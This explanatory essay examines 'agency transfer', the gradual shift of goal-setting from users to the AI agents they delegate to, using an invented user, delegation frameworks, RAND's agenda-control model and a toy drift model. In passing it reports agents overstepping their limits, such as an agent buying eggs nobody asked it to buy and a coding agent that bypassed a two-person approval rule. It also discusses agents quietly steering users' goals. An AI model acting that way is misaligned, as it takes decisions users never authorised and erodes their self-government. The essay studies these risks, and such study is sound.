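# Agency transfer: how people who delegate to AI agents may stop setting their own goals

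## What a person hands over when delegating to an AI agent

Agency transfer is the gradual shift of goal-setting from a person to an AI system they use. The concern is that people who delegate tasks to AI agents and keep accepting the agents' suggestions may, over months or years, stop setting their own goals without ever choosing to. An AI agent carries out steps itself, such as booking, buying, coding or sending messages, while an AI assistant answers, advises and drafts in conversation and leaves the user to act. Many products now do both.

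"Agency transfer" has no settled technical meaning, and similar phrases are used loosely. An article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes every delegated decision as transferring "a small amount of human agency" to a machine. By that standard, a person loses some agency by letting software pick a train seat, which makes the idea hard to deny but not very useful. The narrower sense covers only decisions about which goals to pursue and which goal gives way when two conflict.

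### Means and ends

An end is something a person aims at, and a means is whatever they do to reach it. Aristotle held in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate only about means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*. In his example, a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. *Practical Reason*, in the same encyclopedia, describes a continuing dispute over whether the norms of practical reasoning allow critical reflection on ends or serve only to pick means.

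If people cannot deliberate about their ends, an agent could do all of a person's deliberating without this changing the person's ends, though the agent might still change them in some other way. If people can reason about their ends, they can delegate that reasoning too.

An end can also be a means to a further end. Booking a table is a means to having dinner, dinner is a means to seeing an old friend, and seeing the friend may serve a wish not to live only for work. Someone who says "I only delegate the means" can therefore be right at every level, so we can't tell from the remark which of their aims they have delegated.

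### Five levels of handing over

A person can hand over a task at any of five levels, roughly in order of how much they give up:

1. The steps. The person has settled how to do the thing, and the agent does the clicking and typing.
2. The method. The person names the result and leaves the way there open.
3. The sub-goals. The agent breaks a large goal into smaller ones, and so decides what counts as progress towards it.
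4. The interpretation of a vague request. The agent settles what the person meant.
5. The goal. The agent supplies the thing to aim at.

Users may hand over the middle levels more often than they realise. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that delegating to an agent unavoidably gives it considerable discretion over how to do the work, because people state tasks in short, open phrases such as "fix a piece of code". The agent then has to plan, pick its actions and decide how to report on them. It may also interpret the task more broadly than the user expects. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs near him, without specifying whether it should buy them, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include the case among 695 documented failures between people and agents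 in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*.

A similar ladder appears in research on supply chains. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) describe primary responsibility moving from the human to the agent in a fixed order as the agent's autonomy rises, first for execution, then for forming tasks, then for breaking down goals, and finally for interpreting goals. In their account, the goal itself never moves to the agent.

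In an invented example, Nadia starts using an agent in March. She first asks it to book a table for two at the Italian place on the corner, Friday at eight. She has chosen the restaurant, the day, the time and who she will eat with. She hands over the steps and also the choice of method, so when the online form shows no table at eight, the agent phones to ask about cancellations.

In May she asks the agent to find something for Saturday. People don't have to go up the levels one at a time, and with this request she hands over two at once, interpretation and the choice of sub-goals. The agent has to decide what "something" means (cheap or expensive, near or far, with friends or alone), and it then divides the day into an exhibition, lunch nearby and a train home.

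By September Nadia is tired of asking every week and tells the agent to plan all her weekends. This request covers a longer period than the one in May, and it also requires the agent to rank her aims. The agent could fill one Saturday with an exhibition without ranking anything, but it has to divide fifty weekends among her parents, her friends, rest, exercise and saving money. She has never told anyone how those rank, so the agent infers a ranking from what she has accepted and cancelled. Ranking conflicting aims is part of setting goals, so the fifth level starts to pass to the agent here, half a year before anyone mentions a half marathon.

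The following March the agent proposes that she train for a half marathon in the autumn, citing the Sunday runs she has kept up since October. The agent had put those runs in her calendar. Nadia likes the idea and agrees. She now plans her weekends around training, with early nights on Saturday, long runs on Sunday and fewer dinners on the corner. In her first request she gave the agent a goal and left the legwork to it, but now she is doing the legwork for a goal the agent suggested.

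Accepting one suggestion proves little, since a friend could have suggested the same race. If "transfer" describes Nadia's year at all, it is because the accepted suggestions added up. Few of the aims that now shape her weekends began with her, and she never decided that this should happen.

### Agency and autonomy

Whether Nadia is better or worse off as someone who runs her own life depends on whether we mean her agency or her autonomy. Agency is the capacity to act effectively towards one's goals. Autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself, which includes deciding which goals to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that a person takes as their own and that do not come from manipulation or distorting outside forces.

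Nadia's agency has grown, because she is better at achieving whatever is on her list. She wastes fewer Saturdays, gets tables she would not have got and will probably finish the race. But her autonomy may have shrunk over the same months, because it depends on how those things got on the list.

Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. People who refuse AI help risk becoming ineffective, particularly when they compete with others who accept it. People who take the help risk living by priorities that are "less and less originating in ourselves", a condition he calls "autocomplete for life". In a later lecture, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, he adds a reason why the gain and the loss might arrive together. The higher up a person's chain of judgment the AI enters, the larger the gain in productivity. Giving an agent a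 high-level goal will often work better than managing its every step, and asking it for ideas about what to do is an obvious next move. Koralus offers no measurements for this, but the incentive he describes is plausible, and it would explain how a person could give up setting goals while feeling increasingly capable.

How much autonomy Nadia lost by adopting the half marathon as a goal depends on the definition. Koralus's definition concerns where priorities originate, so she lost some as soon as she adopted a goal that came from software. Under the encyclopedia's definition she may have lost none, because a person can make a borrowed motive their own, and most people's goals came from a parent, a friend or a book. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, mention a stricter philosophical reading of autonomy as the capacity to pursue goals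 without assistance. On that reading, Nadia was already less autonomous when the agent booked the Italian restaurant, just as a person is when they take a taxi. Self-government is the better standard for the question of who sets the goals, because it allows a person to accept any amount of help with the means.

### Where the frameworks leave the goal

Researchers who study delegation to AI have mostly asked how much an agent should do on its own once it has a task. The fullest account of delegation is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026). It defines intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some mechanism for trust between the parties. The transfer of authority distinguishes delegation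 from simply dividing a job into parts.

Several of their distinctions fit Nadia's year. They note that a request can be fine-grained or coarse, and that an agent may have to break a coarse one down further. They also separate objective tasks from subjective ones, whose success is a matter of preference. For a subjective task such as designing a compelling logo, they expect a human to act as "value specifier" and give repeated feedback. Planning a weekend is also highly subjective, yet by September Nadia specifies very little. They also discuss the principal-agent problem, in which a person who acts for someone else may have motives of their own. They describe the harm as damage to the delegator's original intent, which assumes that the intent existed before the delegation and did not change.

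The best-known scale of agent autonomy rests on the same assumption. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and they treat this as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. Autonomy here is a property of the software, so an agent can have a great deal of it without its user losing any personal autonomy. The paper describes five roles for the user and illustrates each with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

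| User's role | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls for help when needed | Suggests searches, summarises reports |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, can take over at any point | Shares the planning and the work |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and direction by message | Plans and carries out the work, asks about preferences |
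| Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions | Chooses sources, data and format, then asks for confirmation |
| Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Makes every decision |

Feng and colleagues use the same request in all five rows so that readers can compare them, and they define the user as whoever issues the initial request. Both choices are sensible for their purpose, but they mean that even the observer, who controls only the off-switch, is still the one who asked for a report on generative AI. The scale cannot show that someone other than the user thought of the question. Nadia counts as an approver in March of the second year because the agent made its proposal while carrying out her standing request.

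Other writers state outright the assumption that the human keeps the goals. Trumpler and colleagues write that "goal ownership remains with the human across all autonomy levels". *Self++* (2026) proposes a design for AI collaboration in which the user delegates an outcome with constraints and the AI stays subordinate to the user's intent, which is supposed to preserve the user's autonomy. A safety report quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Delegation* (2020) treats humans as "the primary seat of agency", partly to avoid having to credit AI systems with a point of view. The assumption also affects what researchers measure. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, sorts them by how much control the human keeps in completing the task, from "AI handles alone" to "complete human involvement". A conversation in which the user did all the work would count as "complete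 human involvement" even if the idea came from the AI.

There are exceptions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reproduces a scale whose middle level has the human and AI coordinating goals as well as tasks. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) allows for the full transfer of goals to an AI, but holds that a transfer is no longer delegation if no one retains authority. Nadia retains all of the authority because she can cancel the training plan any morning. The theory would rightly still class her arrangement as delegation, even though she has stopped coming up with the aims.

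Most frameworks assume for convenience that people who delegate still set their own goals. The argument for agency transfer disputes this assumption, and none of these works sets out to test it. Users seem to want it to be true. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine scenarios from a pool of 45, one for each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health, and in open answers they often favoured letting the AI do much of the work while a human kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. People who feared that automation would take away personal fulfilment wanted less automation.

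These answers are about imagined cases and were collected only once, and willingness can change with use. Participants in the *DoubleAgents* study (2025) rated their comfort with delegating planning at about 5 out of 7 before using a coordination agent and about 6.5 afterwards. Keeping the final say is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as the case of Nadia shows, since she had it throughout.

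### Three things that can drift

Writers on AI agents often warn of drift, a word that covers changes in different things. One is the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into types and found 56 in which an agent moved away from its intended role or from what its user currently wanted. In one, a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers talked it into discounts and giveaways until the business went broke. Nadia's agent would drift in this sense if it slowly began to book restaurants she dislikes.

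Permission given to an agent for one purpose can also stretch to others, and Wang and colleagues count 44 incidents in which this happened. In one, by their account, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug, and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Nadia would face the same problem if she gave the agent her card for restaurant deposits and it used the card to pay a race fee.

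The remaining possibility is that the user's own goals drift, and agency transfer refers only to this. It can happen even when the agent behaves as intended and stays within its permissions. It also differs from dependency, which Wang and colleagues record in 54 incidents, though an incident can fall under several headings and the count covers only publicly recorded cases. In one, a Tesla driver who had come to trust the car's Autopilot system had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the last 37 minutes that it was driving. He had stopped supervising the car, but nothing in the account suggests that the software had changed where he wanted to go.

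Changes in a user's goals are hard to detect by looking for agent failures. Wang and colleagues define an agent as a system that acts towards goals its user has specified, and they have no category for a change in those goals. Their sources would be unlikely to suggest one, since public repositories collect cases of harm or controversy, and a woman who has taken up running has neither to report. They define behavioural drift as a departure from what the user *currently* wants, and Mittal and colleagues likewise define a delegation failure as a departure from what the user expects. If a year of accepted suggestions had moved Nadia's wants and expectations closer to the agent's plans, the agent would appear to improve under both definitions.

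## The argument that reliance moves from execution to goal-setting

A person can rely on an agent for years and keep their own goals. The argument that reliance tends to spread from carrying out goals to setting them has five premises:

1. A delegated goal is incomplete, so carrying it out means choosing among things the user might want.
2. Users mostly accept those choices.
3. What they accept changes, lastingly, what they want or consider next.
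4. Repetition makes the next handover easier and taking the goal back harder.
5. Goals reached this way are not the user's own in a sense that matters.

The argument's conclusion is that people who keep delegating gradually let the agent set their goals, without ever deciding to. Someone can agree that requests are incomplete and that users accept what agents choose, yet reject this conclusion, because accepting a choice may not change what a person wants. The argument therefore also depends on the claims that these choices change people's wants in a lasting way and that this happens repeatedly. It further depends on the claim that the new goals are not the person's own, since otherwise the trend would be an ordinary change of mind rather than a loss.

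### Requests leave gaps

Korinek and Balwit (2022) split delegation into three steps in *Aligned with Whom?*. The person works out her goals, she conveys them to the agent, and the agent turns them into actions. Any of these steps can fail. In one of their examples, Tim tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon", and it wakes his boss at 11 p.m. instead of calling his brother, whom Tim has listed as Jonathan. They also point out that a delegate needs some freedom to apply whatever extra knowledge, skill or time it has. Complete instructions would therefore remove much of the reason for delegating.

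The agent has to fill the gaps. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, it may substitute an incomplete proxy for the user's goal, or let a general assumption about people override a preference that matters to this particular user. Nadia's agent might treat "a good Saturday" as one with no empty hours, or book brunch for her because most people like brunch.

Better agents could close some of these gaps by asking questions, reading a calendar, or inferring a person's goals from what she does. Korinek and Balwit doubted in 2022 that AI systems could resolve ambiguity by common sense, but a current assistant that can see the time and Tim's contacts could well get his request right. Tim knew which Jon he meant, though, whereas Nadia had not decided whether her parents or her savings mattered more, so the agent had no ranking to discover. If it asks her, she may make up an answer on the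 spot, and the wording of the question may influence what she says.

Researchers could separate the two cases by asking people what they want, then giving several agents the same open request on their behalf. If the agents' plans differ on points where people already had a clear view, some agents have misread them, and better engineering should help. If the plans differ where people had no view, the agents are making judgment calls, meaning choices that have more than one defensible answer and depend on priorities or assumptions. The premise is the safest of the five because it nearly follows from the definition of delegation.

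### Users accept what fills the gaps

Checking a choice takes time, and saving time is usually why the user delegated. Rejecting a reasonable suggestion also means thinking of a better one. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* describes an Anthropic experiment in which professional analysts sided with their AI agent on 86% of judgment calls. About half would be expected without the agent's influence. The judgment calls were about method in a study of a fictional farmers' cooperative, so the result doesn't show that people accept an agent's view of how to live.

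TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not necessarily mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. This is right, so an acceptance rate alone can't distinguish good judgment from deference, which is adopting another party's judgment in place of one's own. But the objection doesn't fully establish that the analysts were independent. The researchers had randomly chosen which of two reasonable options each agent would favour, a tendency called the agent's lean. An analyst could weigh every argument carefully and still choose the option that matched the agent's lean, because she would probably have found the opposite case convincing too.

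People also set limits on what they accept. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students using a general-purpose agent decided task by task how far to trust it. They gave it wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but demanded confirmation before irreversible actions that other people would see. They regretted unauthorised actions rather than incorrect output. Wheeler and colleagues similarly found that people wanted to keep the final say.

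These limits apply mainly when the agent is about to act, but a new goal usually comes as advice. When the agent proposed the half marathon, the proposal required nothing of Nadia. A student applying the same limits would probably have allowed it as low-stakes advice. Nadia authorised everything that followed, so her agent took none of the unauthorised actions that the students regretted.

To test this premise, researchers would have to vary the quality of an agent's suggestions and check whether users accept good ones more often than bad ones. They would also have to count suggestions about goals separately from suggestions about how to reach them. Otherwise, a user who rejects half of the agent's restaurant suggestions but accepts every new hobby it proposes would look fairly independent.

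### Accepted choices affect later ones

The argument depends most on its third premise, for which there is little evidence. Accepting a choice could change a person by changing what she likes. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) argue in *The Intercepted Self* that AI assistants increasingly anticipate, or "intercept", what their users were about to initiate. They note that behaviour can form preferences as well as follow from them. If so, an assistant that gets someone to do a thing may also get her to want it. For example, Nadia went running because the runs were in her calendar, and by March she thought of herself as a runner.

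The other way is by changing what she considers. The clearest account of this is a model of group decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the group's choice by agreeing, and a minimal coalition is one that would stop being decisive if it lost a member. In a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of the ten is entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

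They describe three ways people could lose influence: fewer humans may take part in decisions, AI systems may gain decision-making power of their own, or AI systems may shape which options reach the people who decide. They call the last agenda control. In the committee example, all five members could be human and could vote, but an AI system would draw up the shortlist. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three because people would not know about the options the AI had left out.

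An agent can do the same to one person. Suppose Nadia's first choice for Saturday is to visit her parents, followed by seeing an exhibition, going for a long run, and staying in. If the agent offers her the exhibition and the run, she picks the exhibition. If it offers her the run and a day at home, she picks the run. Both choices reflect her own ranking, which the agent has neither altered nor overruled, but the agent has determined how she spends the day by choosing which options to offer.

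The order in which an agent presents options can also affect what a person chooses. Korinek and Balwit note that people pursue several conflicting values, and that their behaviour may not fit any consistent ranking. Nadia might choose her parents over her friends out of duty, her friends over a run because they are more fun, and a run over her parents for her health. If the agent asks her to choose between two of these, and then between her choice and the third, she will end up with the third.

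RAND's model is about collective agency, so it applies only loosely to one person. A committee may have to choose from its agenda, while Nadia can ring her mother without consulting anyone. A shortlist also affects only what she does this Saturday. For it to change her goals, she would have to stop thinking of options that never appear on it. That is a psychological claim, which the mathematics of coalitions can't establish.

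Large effects may also be rare. According to Tech Digest, researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto studied more than 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In about one in 6,000, the assistant appeared to have nudged the user into a decision misaligned with their values. That is evidence against frequent, sudden shifts, but a study that counts single conversations would probably miss a slow one. Nadia might have hundreds of exchanges with her agent in a year, none of which would look like a distortion on its own.

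Schiller and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that an assistant that works best when its user is predictable might reinforce her existing preferences and make it harder for her to notice that she wants something else. Her wants would then stay the same, contrary to the premise, but the agent would still be affecting which goals she has.

Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to agents with different leanings, repeats the agents' suggestions, then removes the agents and asks people months later what they want. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment with some of this design. Participants made the same kind of choice in five rounds, with an AI that predicted either one option or the other, so researchers could see whether repeated predictions affected later decisions. But the whole session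 took about 15 minutes, and the premise requires evidence that changes last after people stop using the agent.

### Handing over gets easier and taking back gets harder

*AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper mainly about learning with generative AI, describes "delegation drift". At first a person tries a problem and then consults the AI. Over time she consults it earlier, until she asks before thinking about the problem herself. Nadia's requests moved the same way between her first March and September.

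Kuhn and colleagues draw on an experiment by K. Bauer and colleagues, who gave people a machine-learning decision aid for repeated rounds and then removed it without warning. The longer people had the aid, the less often they overrode its wrong predictions. After losing it, they performed worse than a control group that had never had one. Kuhn and colleagues also cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people who had worked with AI later skipped problems about twice as often as controls, even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues argue that each time people hand work to AI, working unaided feels harder by comparison, which makes handing over work again more attractive.

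An agent's authority can also grow without a new decision by the user, as Wang and colleagues found in 28 of their 44 incidents of stretched permission. Taking control back also becomes harder for other reasons. Boudreaux says that a society that has handed decisions to AI might lack the expertise to take them back, and would find it hard to remove systems embedded in so many of its institutions. Nadia would face smaller versions of these problems, because she is out of practice at planning a weekend, and her bookings, race entry and early nights are all arranged around the training plan.

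But growing reliance can also be a sensible response to experience. In *DoubleAgents*, people became more comfortable with delegating and said this was because the system had become more predictable and easier to understand. They did not say they would now trust it with every task. Experience can also reduce reliance. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, people who happened to see the aid make an early mistake relied on it much less afterwards, and they did no worse than the control group once the aid was removed.

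How people use AI may matter more than how often they use it. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the 61% who mainly asked for direct solutions got worse at working alone, while the 27% who mainly asked for hints and clarification improved. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used the tool, because the two groups had started at the same level. That is plausible but not certain, since people chose how to use it, and those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to learn.

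All of these experiments measured how well people solve problems or make predictions, not whether they could still decide what to aim at. Someone who has forgotten how to do long division may still know what she wants from life. Testing the effect on goals would require taking agents away from people who have used them for a year and measuring whether, and how quickly, they go back to making their own plans. Until then, researchers could use logs to measure how early in their planning people consult an agent and how often they override it, which is one of the trends Boudreaux suggests measuring.

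### Whether the goals are the user's own

An agent may change someone's goals without harming her. Schiller and colleagues explain the worry about such changes using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that people act freely when they endorse the desires they act on. In his example, a willing and an unwilling addict both take the drug, but only the willing one approves of wanting it, so only his desire is fully his own. Schiller and colleagues ask whether someone can fully own a plan that an assistant predicted, or even carried out, on her behalf. Nadia agreed to the race, but she may never have asked herself whether she wanted to be someone who trains every weekend.

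The best reply comes from Schiller and colleagues' own theory of the self. They hold that preferences arise through a person's relations with the world, so a goal can't be disqualified just because it came from software. They do distinguish an AI assistant from a human one, because the AI has no position or context of its own and exists only in relation to its user's position and context. But it would take a further argument to show why that makes the AI's suggestions less fit to adopt than a friend's.

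Evidence can show whether people endorse the goals they have, but it can't settle what owning a goal requires. Researchers could show users how an agent led them to a goal and which alternatives it left out, then ask whether they still want that goal. If nearly everyone did, someone who judges ownership by endorsement would have to reject this premise in most cases. Someone who cares where priorities originate, as Koralus does, would not be persuaded.

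### How small influences add up

The following model is an illustration with invented values. Let *w* be a user's priority, such as the weight Nadia gives to exercise when it competes with seeing friends, and let *m* be the agent's lean on the same scale. The agent's suggestion *s* mixes the two, and *b* is the share that comes from the agent's lean:

s = (1 − b)w + bm

The user then moves a fraction *a* of the way from her current priority *w* towards the suggestion *s*. The distance from *w* to *s* is b(m − w), so her new priority is w + ab(m − w). Each round therefore multiplies the gap between her priority and the agent's lean *m* by 1 − ab.

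Suppose that a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. Each suggestion then lies halfway between the two positions, and the user moves a tenth of the way towards it, which closes 5% of the remaining gap. With weekly suggestions, the gap halves in about 14 weeks and shrinks by 93% in a year.

This version assumes that nothing pulls the user back. In practice Nadia's friends may complain, or she may remember how much she liked slow Saturdays. Let w₀ be her starting priority and *c* the fraction of the way back to it that she moves each round. Her priority then settles where the two pulls balance:

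resting point = (ab·m + c·w₀) / (ab + c)

Put her starting priority at 0 and the agent's lean at 1, with *a* and *b* as before:

| Pull back per round (c) | After 1 round | After 14 rounds | After 52 rounds | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Small influences add up only if they persist. If nothing pulls the user back toward her original priority, she ends up with the agent's priority. With a pull of 0.2, she moves only a fifth of the way toward it. If she then stopped using the agent, she would lose half of that shift in about three rounds, while a user with no pull would keep her whole shift.

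All three users are in the same place after one round, so an experiment that measures people right after one suggestion can estimate how far they move but can't show which row of the table describes them.

In the model, the fourth premise is a change in *c*, the strength of the pull back. Suppose repeated delegation lowers *c* from 0.2 to 0.05, because the user is out of practice or has stopped seeing the friends who would have complained. The resting point then rises from 0.2 to 0.5 with no change in the agent.

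The result also depends on the agent consistently leaning in one direction. If its lean varied at random around the user's own priority, its effects on her would tend to cancel out. If it learned her priority exactly, *m* would equal *w* and its suggestions would not move her. If it learned her priority from last year's records, it would hold her back as her priority changed, a possibility Schiller and colleagues raise. The model also treats the starting priority as fixed, but people change their minds for good reasons of their own, and a strong pull back to an old priority isn't always a sign of self-government.

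### Whether this is a slippery slope

A slippery-slope argument opposes a harmless first step on the grounds that further small steps will lead to a bad outcome. The argument is weak when there is no reason to expect one step to lead to the next. Some of RAND's language could be criticized as a slippery-slope argument. Moon and Boudreaux warn that no single change appears catastrophic, and Boudreaux says that thousands or millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. Their model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The existence of this state in the model doesn't show that anyone is moving towards it, and they present it as a point from which to measure distance.

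The slippery-slope charge succeeds against the claim that anyone who lets an agent book a table will end up with the agent's goals, but not against the conditional claim that goals will move if the agent's lean is consistent, users keep accepting its suggestions and the resulting shifts last. Researchers could measure each of these conditions, and any of them could turn out to be false. In the model, the shift also levels off, and a user with a strong enough pull back toward her original goals stops near where she began. Kuhn and colleagues likewise present delegation drift as a testable hypothesis about what can go wrong, not as an inevitable outcome.

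The argument also doesn't imply that the first step, delegating execution, was a mistake. Boudreaux says that in many ways his own agency has grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could. He also sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, since he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. In the model, this habit strengthens the pull back because it gives him a record of where he started. Nadia's closest equivalent is the agent's log of what she accepted and cancelled, which leaves out everything the agent never suggested.

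## How relying on an agent differs from relying on a tool

People have long used tools for parts of their work without losing control of their goals. Someone can use a calculator for forty years and still decide for herself what to calculate. If relying on an agent has a different effect, some difference between agents and tools must explain it.

The table compares typical versions of six things people rely on, using five features that matter to the argument: whether each one interprets requests, favors some options when a choice depends on values, offers anything unprompted, adapts to its user, and produces results the user can check against her own standard. One of the six is a recommender system, which is software that selects and ranks items such as films or posts for a user.

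| | Interprets the request | Leans on value-laden choices | Offers things unprompted | Adapts to the user | User can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No | No | Yes, by redoing the sum |
| Satellite navigation | Slightly, when two places share a name | Slightly, towards the fastest road | Rarely | Slightly | Mostly, since she arrives or doesn't |
| Search engine | Yes | Yes, through its ranking | Rarely | Somewhat | Partly, since she sees only what ranks highly |
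| Recommender system | Usually has no request to interpret | Yes, towards whatever its operator rewards | Yes | Yes | Partly, since she knows if she liked the film but not what she missed |
| Human adviser | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Partly, and she can ask a second adviser |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Yes | Easily for steps, poorly for goals |

The human adviser has all of these features too, but the agent is unusual compared with the tools because it combines them. When it interprets a request, it fills in what the user left unstated, and its lean pushes those choices in one direction. Its unprompted offers let it suggest goals as well as methods. The effect of adaptation depends on what the agent learns. An agent that had learned Nadia's priorities perfectly would not change them, but one that had learned only which proposals she tends to accept might change them faster.

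The most important difference is what the user can check the result against. A calculator's sum can be checked against the right answer, which depends on neither the calculator nor the person using it. If an agent books the wrong restaurant table, Nadia can compare the booking with what she asked for. But when it suggests that she run a half marathon, she can judge the suggestion only by her own priorities, and a year of accepting its suggestions may already have changed those.

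### Three hard cases

Some navigation apps act as a tool when they find the way to an address the driver typed in, and as a recommender when they suggest a stop, such as a café near the route. The comparison therefore has to apply to what a product is doing at the time, not to the product as a whole. An agent also does both jobs, often in a single reply, which makes it harder for a user to notice when it switches between them.

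A fitness tracker complicates the comparison. A basic one only counts steps, so it has almost none of the five features. But a person who bought it to get healthier may end up pacing the kitchen at eleven at night to reach 10,000. Her aim has changed from health to a number, without any interpretation or adaptation by the device. So a product doesn't need the five features to change someone's goals, but they do affect how far the change can spread and how easily the person can notice it. The tracker's target is the same every day, she can say what it is, and it concerns one part of her life. An agent's leanings don't appear on any display, and they can affect every decision she brings to the agent.

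A trusted human secretary is the hardest case for the view that relying on an agent threatens self-government in a way that relying on a tool does not. After fifteen years, a good secretary interprets vague instructions, has views about which meetings matter, raises things unasked and knows the boss's habits. The boss's aims may well come to depend on what the secretary puts in the diary. This arrangement has every feature that supposedly makes agents different, but most people would not call it a loss of self-government.

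Some bosses do seem to lose control of their goals to a secretary in this way, but the two cases also differ. A boss can ask a secretary why a meeting went in the diary and test the answer against years of working together. A secretary goes home at night and usually covers only working life, while an agent is available at all hours for any subject, so it can make many more suggestions in a year. Secretaries also differ from one another, while millions of people can use agents that run on the same model and may share its biases. These differences suggest that an agent's influence would be more frequent and more uniform than a secretary's.

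### The view that tools have always shaped aims

The main objection to treating agents as different from tools is that every tool has influenced its users' aims. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that "we make technology and technology makes us back". It gives the examples of writing, which changed how people remember, and the clock, which made work easier to coordinate but regimented people's days. The essay sorts technologies into those that augment people, configure their choices, simulate their judgment or replace it, and says most do more than one.

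The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed a theory of technological mediation, which holds that technologies help shape how people perceive the world and what they do in it. One of his best-known examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan can present the fetus as a possible patient, which gives expectant parents a decision they would not otherwise have faced. This happens even though nobody asks the scanner for advice and its images don't recommend any option.

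Andy Clark and David Chalmers raise a different challenge in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents can count among his beliefs. If an agent could be part of Nadia's mind in the same way, the goals it supplied would already be hers, and no agency would have passed from her to anyone else.

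"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also consciously endorsed its contents at some point in the past, though the paper is less definite about whether this is required. Nadia's agent is always available and easy to consult, and she may trust it automatically. But she has not endorsed its contents, because it inferred a ranking of her aims that she has never seen. Automatic trust helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind, but when the content comes from someone else, it also lets any bias in that content go unchecked.

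The objection refutes the claim that tools are neutral and agents are not, since the two differ only in degree on each of the five features. But a difference of degree can still matter, and the Cosmos essay itself doesn't conclude that AI is just another tool. It argues that when options arrive already composed, a person shifts from originating choices to selecting among them, and so gets less practice in deliberating. It also notes, as a safeguard, that people tend to ask language models for recommendations, whereas most recommender systems supply them automatically.

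### Products that propose tasks unprompted

That safeguard is weakening, because developers now sell agents that don't wait for a request. *Unprompted*, a post on the blog Agents and Agency, compares a chat assistant to a nail gun and an agent to a general contractor, who looks up the local rules, finds the materials, designs the layout and also does the hammering. The author worries about the next step, when an agent knows someone well enough to suggest building a playhouse nobody asked for.

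OpenAI has released several products of this kind. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that did research overnight, using a person's past chats and feedback, and presented the results as cards the next morning. OpenAI argued that asking questions is "limited by what you know to ask for" and leaves the user to work out the next step. Its examples included ideas for dinner and next steps towards a longer-term goal, such as training for a triathlon. The user in that example had already chosen the triathlon, whereas Nadia's agent proposed the race to her.

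According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, the feature chose topics for its proactive updates using memory, ratings, connected apps and news. It included material related to what the person had already explored, so that she would see new topics as well as familiar ones. Someone who had asked about her urban garden might receive research on tomato varieties, in case she wanted to plant them. OpenAI later retired Pulse and moved these updates into scheduled tasks. A user can now ask once for daily suggestions based on her chats and emails, and receive them without asking again.

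In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as always-on agents that keep working between conversations. The instructions begin "Give your dot a goal", so the user is still meant to set the goal. By December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* was advertising agents that "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves.

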